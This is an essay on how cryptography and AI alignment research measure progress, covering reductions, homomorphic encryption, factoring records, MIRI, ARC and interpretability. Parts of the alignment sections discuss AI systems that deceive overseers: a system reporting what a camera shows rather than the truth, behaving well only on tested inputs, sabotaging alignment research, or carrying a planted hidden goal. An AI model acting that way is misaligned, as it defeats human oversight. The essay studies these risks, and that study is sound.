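Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time. Its public key includes *N*, the product of two secret primes. A number counts as a square if it is the remainder when some *r*² is divided by *N*. Someone who knows the primes can easily recognise squares. Without them, a quick test rules out some non-squares, but nobody knows an efficient way to sort the numbers that pass. The public key also contains one non-square, *y*, that passes the test. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random *r* and sends the remainder when *r*² is divided by *N*. To encrypt a 1,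 the sender does the same with *y* × *r*². The recipient, who knows the primes, reads a square as 0 and a non-square as 1.

The proof is a *reduction*, which turns any successful attack into a solution to the hard problem. Suppose someone has a program that wins the game 60% of the time. They could use it to find out whether a number *z* that passes the quick test is a square:

1. Multiply *z* by a fresh random square, which doesn't change whether it is a square.
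2. Toss a coin. On heads, also multiply by *y*, which turns squares into non-squares and the reverse.
3. Give the result to the program as if it were an encrypted bit, and reverse its answer if the coin came up heads.
4. Repeat 101 times and take the majority answer.

Each answer is right 60% of the time, so the majority answer is right about 98% of the time. A program that breaks the encryption could therefore be used to recognise squares, so if no efficient program can recognise squares, none can break the encryption.

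The scheme was wasteful because it encrypted each bit as a number hundreds of digits long. Blum and Goldwasser later designed one about as fast as RSA and proved that it reveals nothing to an eavesdropper unless factoring is easy.

Reductions let cryptographers make progress that others could check, at a time when they had few customers. A new paper could rely on a safer assumption, allow for a stronger attacker or make a scheme more efficient, and a reviewer could verify the claim without waiting for someone to attack the scheme. The few dozen researchers who tried to break schemes couldn't test every new one, but reductions let them and other mathematicians concentrate on a handful of problems that many schemes shared. Some AI researchers now want similar definitions for alignment.

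### What a proof leaves out

These proofs assume that factoring or recognising squares is hard. Nobody has proved either, and doing so would also settle whether P equals NP, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

The definition can also assume too weak an attacker. In the game above, the attacker never sees anything decrypted. Michael Rabin designed a variant of RSA in 1978 and proved that breaking it is as hard as factoring. Diffie called this proof "a two-edged sword", since it also means that an attacker who persuades the key's owner to decrypt a suitably chosen message can use the answer to factor *N*. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher found a related weakness in web servers. Their error messages revealed whether a tampered message had decrypted into the right format, which let an attacker read a recorded session after about a million attempts. Cryptographers now usually demand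 security in a harder game, where the attacker can have any message decrypted except the target.

A proof about numbers doesn't cover the devices and people that use them. Attackers have recovered keys by measuring how long a chip takes or how much power it uses, and Hellman told Stanford Magazine that people still choose bad keys. The proof may also guarantee less security than it seems to. The reduction above ran the attacker's program 101 times. If a reduction has to run it a trillion times, an attack could be a trillion times faster than solving the hard problem without contradicting the proof.

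### Computing on data that stays encrypted

In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a computer could process data without decrypting it. If it could, a hospital could send encrypted records to an outside company and get back an encrypted analysis without the company learning anything.

RSA already allows part of this. The encrypted forms of 2 and 3 are 128 and 79. Their product is 10,112, which leaves a remainder of 99 when divided by 527, and 99 is the encrypted form of 6. Anyone can therefore multiply encrypted numbers without knowing what they are, but RSA offers no way to add them. A scheme that allowed unlimited addition and multiplication could run any program, because a computer's basic operations on bits can be built from those two. Cryptographers call this *fully homomorphic encryption*.

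Cryptographers spent 31 years without finding a scheme that allowed any number of additions and multiplications on encrypted data, and for most of that time they couldn't say how close they were. Several schemes allowed only addition. In 2005 Dan Boneh, Eu-Jin Goh and Kobbi Nissim published one that allowed any number of additions and a single multiplication. Nobody could tell whether this was nearly the whole answer or a dead end. Cryptographers could leave the question open because they had plenty of other problems to work on.

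Craig Gentry, one of Boneh's doctoral students at Stanford, found a construction in 2009. In his scheme, random noise hides the contents of each encrypted message. Each operation adds to the noise, and too much noise makes the message unreadable. Suppose the noise starts at 2, each multiplication squares it, and decryption fails above 1,000. Three multiplications raise the noise to 4, 16 and then 256, but a fourth raises it to 65,536, so the message can no longer be decrypted.

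Gentry solved this by refreshing the message before that happened. Decryption is a calculation, so a computer can perform it on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the private key. This produces a new encryption of the same message with a fixed amount of noise. If that amount is 16, the computer can multiply once more, which raises the noise to 256, then refresh again and repeat this indefinitely. The difficult part was designing a scheme whose decryption was simple enough to run within its own noise limit.

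The first versions were extremely slow. In 2011 Gentry and Shai Halevi reported that one refresh took about 30 minutes at their largest setting. In 2016 Ilaria Chillotti and colleagues reported one that took less than 0.1 seconds. The two schemes aren't strictly comparable, but the later refresh was more than ten thousand times faster. Apple began using homomorphic encryption in 2024 to let iPhones look up unknown callers without revealing the number to the database. Long programs still run far more slowly on encrypted data than on ordinary data.

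Gentry's construction had no immediate use, but it gave researchers a running time to reduce. Within two years DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding a program to speed up computation on encrypted data. Setting speed targets for such a program would have been hard in 2008, before the construction was published.

### The factoring records

The main evidence that a problem is hard is that skilled people have tried and failed to solve it. To make such attempts visible, the company that sold RSA published a list of numbers for anyone to factor, with prizes of up to $200,000, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. The company has since closed the contest, but people still work through the list.

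The numbers in the table are products of two primes, like real RSA keys. The last column estimates the work each takes with the number field sieve, the best publicly known method. It uses the standard rough formula, in which the work grows as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

| Length of *N* | First factored publicly | Work, relative to 829 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 768 bits | December 2009 | 0.16 |
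| 829 bits | February 2020 | 1 |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 7 |
| 1,024 bits | not yet | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | not yet | about 200 billion |

Eric Lu factored the 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit one. Cook's *New RSA number factored* rates the 862-bit number as only as secure as a 74-bit conventional key. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that both men used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on idle graphics processors. Weis said that many organisations that own large numbers of these chips could now factor 1,024-bit keys.

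The factoring record stood for six and a half years and then rose twice in 16 days, although nobody had discovered a new method and the new numbers needed only about seven times as much work. The old record therefore reflected how much effort people were willing to make, as well as how hard factoring is. The record is also only a minimum for what can be factored, since an intelligence agency that could factor larger numbers would have good reason to keep that secret.

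Forecasts based on known methods can also be badly wrong. The 1977 *Scientific American* column that introduced RSA was titled as being about a cipher that "would take millions of years to break". In 1994, volunteers factored the column's 129-digit challenge number using methods that hadn't existed in 1977. The table suggests that 2,048-bit keys, which many websites use, will be safe from the number field sieve for a long time, but we can't tell from it whether someone will find a better method or build a different kind of computer.

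### Protection against a machine nobody has built

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently and break Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. Nobody has built one large enough, but an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists. If messages must stay secret for 20 years and replacing the world's encryption takes 10, a large enough quantum computer built within the next 30 years could expose some messages that still need to be secret.

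Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers have no known efficient way to solve. Researchers can't test it against the quantum computers it is meant to resist, but they can look for attacks on paper and try the ones that run on existing computers. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited everyone to do this in an open competition. NIST had good reason to make it open, because the NSA had weakened an earlier federal standard in the 1970s and denied it for years. The NSA had negotiated the standard's key down from 64 bits to 56, which made searching every possible key 256 times quicker.

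NIST received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. Competing teams spent years attacking one another's designs. In 2022 two attacks succeeded without a quantum computer. In February Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a 2005 design that was one of three finalists for digital signatures. He recovered a key at the lowest security level in about 53 hours on a laptop. In July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST had moved into a further round weeks before. They recovered a key from its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

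The competition worked, since both designs failed before they could become standards. But SIKE's approach had survived for 11 years, and the attack relied on a 1997 theorem from a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew. Years of survival are weaker evidence of security when the people best equipped to break a scheme haven't looked at it. Robert McEliece's scheme, by contrast, has withstood attacks since 1978. Diffie wrote in 1988 that probably nobody had considered using it, partly because its public keys were about a million bits long, yet it reached the same late round as SIKE. GCHQ kept its successes secret in the 1970s, but Hannigan said its security arm had since released details of a quantum-safe design that hadn't worked, so that others could learn from it.

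In August 2024 NIST published three standards, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. Two of the three rely on lattices, grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, which also underlie most homomorphic encryption. A breakthrough in attacking lattice-based schemes could therefore damage both fields. As a precaution, NIST based one of the signature standards on different mathematics, and in 2025 it chose a backup for key agreement that relies on error-correcting codes.

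The standards also create demand for a product whose success nobody can see. Vendors hesitate to use algorithms that NIST hasn't approved, and in 2024 the agency proposed ending federal approval of RSA and similar methods by 2035. Several browsers and large websites already combine old and new key agreement, so an attacker has to break both. This adds about two kilobytes to each new connection, but users would be no worse off than before if the new scheme were broken, as SIKE was.

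## Theoretical alignment research

Since the 2000s, a small part of the AI alignment field has been looking for a way to work out on paper whether a system far more capable than humans would do what people intend. One way would be to define alignment precisely enough to prove that a system is aligned, as Goldwasser and Micali defined "secure" before proving their encryption secure, but no such definition exists. The work produces nothing a company can sell, and for most of its history the researchers couldn't say how much work was left.

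### MIRI and the search for concepts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was the first to try. In 2014 its researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out an agenda that became known as agent foundations. They argued that even a programmer with unlimited computing power wouldn't know what program to write to get a system that reliably pursues a chosen goal. Questions they and their colleagues worked on included:

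- How should a system reason about a world that contains the system itself?
- How can it decide whether to trust a smarter successor whose choices it can't predict?
- Why would a system with a goal let people switch it off?
- What probability should it give a mathematical statement that it hasn't had time to prove or disprove?

MIRI made its clearest progress on probabilities for unproved statements. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with these, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. For example, the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰ either is a 7 or isn't. The theory therefore gives a probability of 1 or 0 that it is a 7, even though someone who can't calculate the digit would sensibly say 10%.

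In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues defined good reasoning of this kind by imagining a market. Every day an algorithm sets prices for shares in mathematical statements, and a share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can run reasonably quickly. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the algorithm keeps pricing statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader who sells a share in each collects 15 cents and pays out $1 about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 5 cents per share. Those profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's price must eventually settle near 10 cents.

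The paper proved that such an algorithm exists and that many other desirable properties follow from the same definition. For example, a logical inductor learns to predict patterns among provable statements well before anyone proves them. Any mathematician could check the proofs. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the definition constrains it only in the long run, so it may make many mistakes first. MIRI had no way to tell how many other concepts it was missing, so nobody could say how much progress the result represented toward an aligned AI system.

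The work on logical induction helped MIRI raise money. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed some of MIRI's earlier papers and compared them to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000. A year later, after an outside machine-learning researcher had praised the logical induction work, it gave $3.75 million over three years. One theorem that an outsider could evaluate seems to have helped more than years of arguments about why the agenda mattered.

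In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private, which made its work harder to judge. In 2020 it said that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had made too little progress. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its agent foundations team left that year. MIRI had concluded that companies would build dangerous systems before anyone solved the problems it was working on, but it hadn't shown that those problems were insoluble, so the agenda ended without anyone learning whether it would have worked.

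### A diamond and a tampered camera

Paul Christiano, who had run an alignment team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. ARC had a reputation for being unusually abstract, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. Its first major report, published in December 2021, described a problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating the locks and traps, while people watch through a camera. A thief could tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens and take the real one. The system might well have detected the theft, since it has to predict events in the vault, but the people would still see a diamond. ARC wanted a way to train the system to answer truthfully when people ask whether the diamond is there.

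Rewarding correct answers in cases that people can check, the obvious method, could teach the system either to report what it knows or to report what a person watching the camera would believe. Both habits produce the same answers in every case people can check, so the training doesn't favor the honest one. The answers differ only when the camera footage is misleading, which is when people most need the truth.

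ARC offered prizes for ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in early 2022, though none solved the problem. Its staff judged each proposal by trying to invent a situation in which the method would still train a dishonest system. The test was demanding but produced no score that contestants could try to raise, and they depended on ARC to tell them whether they had made progress.

ARC also depended on donors. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, ARC gave up a $1.25 million grant from FTX's foundation. ARC paused hiring in January 2024, according to its posts, and Christiano left that year to work on AI safety for the US government.

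Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to solve the vault problem by explaining why the camera normally shows a diamond, so that they could notice when it showed one for a different reason. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the physicist Mike Winer admits that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. The idea is now mostly on hold while ARC works on what an explanation is.

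### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a narrower goal. The simplest way to estimate how often an AI system does something disastrous is to run it on random inputs and count, but this fails when disasters are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a disaster that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The combined chance is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each condition separately, with about 3 million runs in all, and multiply the results.

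ARC wants algorithms that use such structure automatically by analysing a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It doesn't expect people to be able to read the explanations, which could be as large as the network itself. But it requires the algorithms to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, a sampling algorithm estimates that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic algorithm may count those hundred inputs, but it must base any conclusion about the rest on the weights. ARC requires this because a deceptive system might behave well on every input that people test.

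A single artificial neuron is enough to show how calculation can replace sampling. Suppose it adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is then exactly

5 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 1.995

A tester who ran the neuron on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03 and would need 40,000 inputs to halve the error.

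Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent or bell-shaped. ARC's main method, *cumulant propagation*, passes a statistical summary from each layer to the next. The summary includes each neuron's average and how pairs of neurons vary together. With more compute, it can also include how groups of three or four vary together.

Outsiders can check whether ARC's method works. For a small network, they can find the true average almost exactly by running an enormous number of samples, then give ARC's method and random sampling the same amount of computing and see which comes closer. Earlier, ARC had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress", according to *Competing with sampling*. Now that there is one, outsiders can tell whether they have improved on ARC's method without asking its staff, and ARC can tell when its method does worse than sampling.

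ARC has had some success by this standard. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. For *n* neurons in each layer and a typical error of ε, the computing time grows as:

- *n*²/ε² for random sampling
- *n*/ε² for ARC's best method

The method's advantage therefore grows as layers get wider. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough target error and neurons that apply polynomial functions. In experiments with more typical neurons, on networks with four hidden layers of 256, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage also grew as the estimated event became rarer, and rare events matter most for safety. ARC's *Mechanistic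 estimation for expectations of random products* describes competitive methods for several problems outside neural networks.

But these networks were untrained, so they contained none of the learned structure that might make a real system dangerous. ARC plans to start with random weights and then track each piece of structure as training adds it. Winer gives a reason from cryptography for watching the training. Most cryptographers believe it's possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its behaviour. If a network's weights could end up scrambled in the same way, studying the finished network might be hopeless.

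### A network with 432 parameters

ARC also published some trained networks that it couldn't explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), whereas leading language models have billions or more. ARC spent most of its time on those trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

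| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | wrong about once in 13,000 | full understanding, far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | near-full understanding, roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial understanding, no competitive estimate |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided all possible inputs into a few regions and worked out from the weights what the network does in each. They predicted its error rate with a handful of calculations, where sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The number of regions grows exponentially as the network processes longer lists, so this method soon becomes impractical.

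The 432-parameter network has 16 internal neurons. ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. They mostly track the largest number so far, leaving out one or another recent number. The researchers then used the same idea to build by hand a network that was right 99% of the time. They still couldn't calculate from the trained network's weights why it is right 95.3% of the time, as opposed to 90% or 99%. This test revealed a gap in their understanding that a persuasive description might have hidden, since many people would already have said that they understood the network.

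Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In the discussion under his post *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". One commenter replied with an AI-written summary of a private tool that had supposedly calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights. Its answer matched the sampled figure to six decimal places. This is suspicious because accuracy measured on a million samples would typically be off by about 0.0002, so a correct calculation should differ from it slightly. The match suggests that the tool had analysed the same sample, which wouldn't meet ARC's challenge.

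### The first rounds of ARC's contest

In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest whose prizes eventually totaled $150,000. According to AIcrowd, contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron. The grader scores the program on its error and on how much of its allotted compute it uses. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but expected the best ones to use no sampling.

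Sampling won the first prize round, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, and many used inputs spread more evenly than random ones. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's AI-assisted survey, describes the most promising mechanistic entry. That entry had 77% less error than a comparable version of ARC's own method, but nearly eight times as much as a leading form of evenly spread sampling on the same networks. Judging by the survey's figures, its contest score was also about 2.6 times worse than that of plain random sampling, the baseline ARC wants to match.

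The organisers then changed the network to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, saying openly that they wanted to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error is at most proportional to

(*L*/*n*)^*K*

where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the number of neurons in each, and *K* is the size of the largest groups the method tracks. With *K* = 3, the change cuts this limit by a factor of 512. Contestants had until 17 October 2026 to enter the new round. A win there would still be useful, but it wouldn't cancel the earlier defeat, because ARC believes that a method that matches sampling exists for every kind of network, including deep ones.

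The contest was also subject to Goodhart's law. The two best scores on the first round's public leaderboard were better than any published technique could explain, and they disappeared when the organisers rescored the entries. For the second round, the organisers banned any calculation that their software couldn't count. A numerical target makes progress visible, but someone has to keep checking that contestants are raising their scores by solving the problem.

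Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks it less likely than not that finding one is about as easy as training the network. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will know within 6 to 12 months. MIRI could never have told its donors that. The prospect of an early answer makes a project that will probably fail much easier to fund, because donors can expect to stop paying fairly soon if the idea is wrong.

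### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, began with a design for a complete system. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the program a budget of £59 million and argues that hardly anyone had worked on quantitative safety guarantees. The program's first director was the mathematician David Dalrymple, known as davidad.

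Under the original plan, people would write a mathematical model of part of the world, such as a power grid, and a specification of what must never happen in it. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid and prove that the proposal met the specification in the model, at least with a stated probability. A much simpler program would check the proof and block any proposal whose proof failed. People wouldn't have to trust the AI system, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

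ARIA planned to build the tools for writing models and checking proofs, train AI systems to use them, and then test the results in industry. It also funded six teams to connect the specifications with ethics, social values and governance. In June 2025 it was looking for a single team to lead the main phase of the machine-learning work, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). By the end of the year ARIA had decided to expand the tools instead of pursuing that part of the plan.

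Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple and issued a second version of the program's thesis. ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The agency has committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA says the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

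ARIA (2025) explained that it chose such applications partly because AI might change society sooner than it had expected. The program therefore had to be useful sooner, and researchers get feedback much faster in information technology. The agency also had a precedent in a DARPA project, which had shown a decade earlier that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure.

Software also avoids much of the original plan's hardest problem, which is modelling the world accurately. A proof about a power grid doesn't cover events that were left out of the model of the grid. A program is already a precise object, so a proof can be about the code itself, although it still relies on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker. The new projects could therefore produce something useful within a few years. But even if all eight succeed, they will provide little evidence about whether anyone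 can write an adequate model and specification for an AI system that acts in the wider world.

### Alice, Bob and the pull of easier problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that the field drifts towards tractable work. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most of its researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He explains the drift with a story about two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge between them. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress and carries on, and funders keep paying him. As more newcomers follow these two paths, most of the people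 left in the field work on problems like Bob's.

As in the simulations of cautious laboratories described earlier, no one in this story has to act in bad faith. Wentworth adds that people also flinch when they see that a tampered sensor could hide the failures they need to learn from, and that they go back to something easier because they see no way to begin. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can find a place to start, and have them work mostly apart from the existing field.

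The story explains why people would drift towards tractable work, but it doesn't show that the work is useless. Wentworth says his model is compatible with the easy problems being the right ones. He assumes they mostly aren't, and links to other essays for the argument. If Bob's work on debate turns out to help people supervise AI systems that outperform them, the process that kept him and lost Alice will have served the field well.

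The programs in this section fit the story only in part. MIRI did much as Alice did, moving to policy after years without enough progress. ARC kept going by finding a measurable problem within the one she couldn't solve, partly with the help of a physicist, as Wentworth would recommend. He could still fairly ask whether studying random networks is just another case of searching under the streetlight. ARC will have a good answer only if its methods start to work on trained networks.

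In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about work that people can check. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number. In what he calls normal science, including mathematics, people can test a prediction or check a proof. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement. A good deal of alignment research is normal science, so Carlsmith expects that people could hand much of it to AI systems and still tell good results from bad.

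He also argues that this would help with the conceptual part. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI systems, how to detect deception, and how an AI system that is reliable on checkable questions behaves on ones that people can't check. People might learn from the results when to trust such a system's conceptual work. Even those who agree with Wentworth about which problems are hard could then approach those problems through checkable research.

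Carlsmith's proposal would fail if good behaviour on checkable questions didn't carry over to questions that are harder to check. He acknowledges that an AI system working against its supervisors could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. He also doubts that current methods would let crowdworkers judge new research in string theory, even with AI help. His argument gives a funder good reason to pay for checkable work, but not only for that, because somebody still has to find out whether the results carry over.

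### When proofs become cheap

AI systems became much better at mathematics in 2026. In a test that Nature reported in June, four of them attempted ten new research-level problems, and human specialists formally graded the answers. A month earlier, an OpenAI chatbot had solved an 80-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős, and AI systems have proved much harder theorems since. MIRI had only a handful of mathematicians, but a small theory group can now attempt far more proofs than MIRI could. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* encourages contestants to use language models, partly to see how far the models can get on a problem with a clear score.

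In both of Nature's examples, however, people had already stated the problem. Theoretical alignment researchers often don't know what they should try to prove. For logical induction, the definition was at least as important as the theorem, and for the tampered camera, nobody has found a definition that works.

When proofs take little effort to produce, they can help researchers test dozens of definitions and waste less time on faulty ones. The first version of ARC's conjecture was, in effect, that every network has a short explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling. This is trivially true, because the explanation could simply state the average. ARC fixed the problem by requiring one explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. An AI system asked to prove the first version might well have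 returned the trivial proof at once and exposed the mistake.

But a definition can pass every such test and still fail to capture what people care about. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and Winer thinks the most neglected part of its agenda is what to align an AI system to. A theorem prover can't settle either question, because people first have to decide what the words should mean. Christiano is hiring someone to automate as much of ARC's technical work as possible, but he warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. If so, ARC's researchers will still have to choose the definitions themselves, even though automation will get them proofs faster.

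## Mechanistic interpretability: full understanding or near-term use

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, unlike the Alignment Research Center, want explanations of neural networks that people can read. They try to explain what a network does through the computations inside it, and for years the field's leading teams hoped to do this for entire networks. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team gave up that aim to pursue work that could be used sooner, and a year later Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Between the two announcements, a researcher at a start-up argued that full understanding was much closer than people had feared.

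Mechanistic interpretability researchers have two advantages over neuroscientists who map brains: they can record every artificial neuron at once, and they can repeat an experiment as often as they like. Their work is still hard because nobody designed the network's connections. Training adjusts the connections until the model predicts text well, but the people who run the training don't learn how the finished model makes its predictions.

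### An assurance that needs the whole network

Researchers wanted full explanations of models largely so that they could rule things out. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, described the traditional hope of reverse-engineering a model completely and then being able to say for sure that it contained no deception. A partial explanation can't support that claim. If researchers have explained 95% of a model and found nothing dishonest, the other 5% could still contain a small deceptive mechanism. Most of the benefit therefore comes only once the explanation is complete.

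By July 2025 Nanda had adopted a less ambitious aim, which the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that month, summarised as picking up "90% of the concepts [a model] is using 90% of the time" and relying on other safety methods to fill the gaps. This aim is much easier to achieve, and researchers get some benefit before they achieve it, but it does not offer the assurance that made the original aim attractive.

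The original aim still attracted people and money because early results on small networks looked so good. *The Story So Far*, an account of the field for general readers, describes researchers finding a pattern of activity that represented God in a network of just 512 neurons, and tens of millions of dollars in funding followed.

### Sparse autoencoders and their two scores

The God pattern involved several neurons because single neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. The best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. *The Story So Far* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A network of 512 neurons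 has 130,816 pairs, far too many for a person to check, and real combinations can involve any number of neurons.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to do this sorting automatically. It describes the first network's activity at any moment as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *x* is the activity of all the neurons in one part of the network. Each *d* is a fixed pattern, which researchers call a feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. The list contains many more features than there are neurons, but for any given piece of text nearly all the *f*s should be zero. In the classic version, training minimises

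(reconstruction error)² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first part is small when the sum closely matches the real activity, and the second is small when few features are active. λ sets how much weight the second part gets.

Suppose a network has only two neurons and the autoencoder has learned three features: "cat" is the pattern (1, 0), "chair" is (0, 1) and "bread" is (0.6, 0.8). Activity of (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 of cat plus 1.6 of chair, or 2 of bread. Both match exactly, but the second uses one feature instead of two and has a smaller total (2 instead of 2.8), so the autoencoder learns to represent the activity as bread. The method assumes that the simpler description is usually the one the network uses.

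If the activity is (1.3, 1.5), the best description using bread alone is 1.98 of it, which leaves an error of 0.14. The squared error is about 0.5% of the squared activity. Adding a second feature would remove the error but make the description less sparse. Every autoencoder has this tradeoff, so researchers report two scores together. One is reconstruction, which they often measure by putting the rebuilt activity back into the model and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. The other is sparsity, the average number of active features. An improved autoencoder reconstructs the activity better with the same average number of active features.

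The scores are easy to calculate and compare, but a researcher can't tell from them whether the missing 0.14 is noise or something the model uses.

### What DeepMind's team learned by using them

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues concluded that they had made significant tactical mistakes by relying on the two scores, error and sparsity. They had found designs with less error at the same sparsity and shown that the technique still worked on leading models. But an error of zero was unrealistic, and they couldn't say how low it had to be or what anyone could do with an autoencoder that reached that level. They had taken up the technique to make a model's activity readable in general, but after the first six months they knew little more about whether it could.

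The error also seemed to contain real information. Nanda and colleagues note that larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left out. The researchers saw no sign of the error going away.

They learned more once they tried to use autoencoders for practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar text better than an ordinary *probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activity. This was mostly wrong. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which aims to remove a piece of knowledge from a model. In one outside result, autoencoders seemed to make better detectors of personal information, but worse ones on English text alone.

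The technique did much better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. For example, it revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and it helped researchers find a goal that others had hidden in a model. In his talk, Nanda said that simple methods work better when the researcher already has a concept in mind, but that autoencoders are "actually pretty great" at suggesting what to investigate when the researcher doesn't.

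The team cut back its work on autoencoders after a comparison with simpler methods, because autoencoders didn't seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. An autoencoder has the same reconstruction and sparsity scores whether someone uses it for discovery, where it is strong, or for classification, where it is often weaker than a probe, so two more years of improving those scores might not have exposed the difference between the two uses.

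### A task that would change your mind

The team now chooses a North Star, its term for a goal that would bring people closer to handling very capable AI safely, and then a *proxy task* that it can try on today's models. It judges a proxy task by asking whether success would make researchers believe they had made progress towards the North Star. If not, they need a different task.

Suppose a research program aims to detect deception in future models. A 10% fall in reconstruction error is only weak evidence that its approach will eventually work, since an approach that won't work could produce the same fall. A team that uncovers a hidden goal in a model has better evidence, because a method that revealed nothing about models' goals would probably not have found it.

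Sam Marks and colleagues ran a planted test of this kind. They trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers, who didn't know what it was, to find it. Nanda and colleagues admire the exercise but point out that the investigators could search the training data. A small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some investigators succeeded with little more than a clever text search. If a model developed a bad goal by accident, its training data might not contain such documents.

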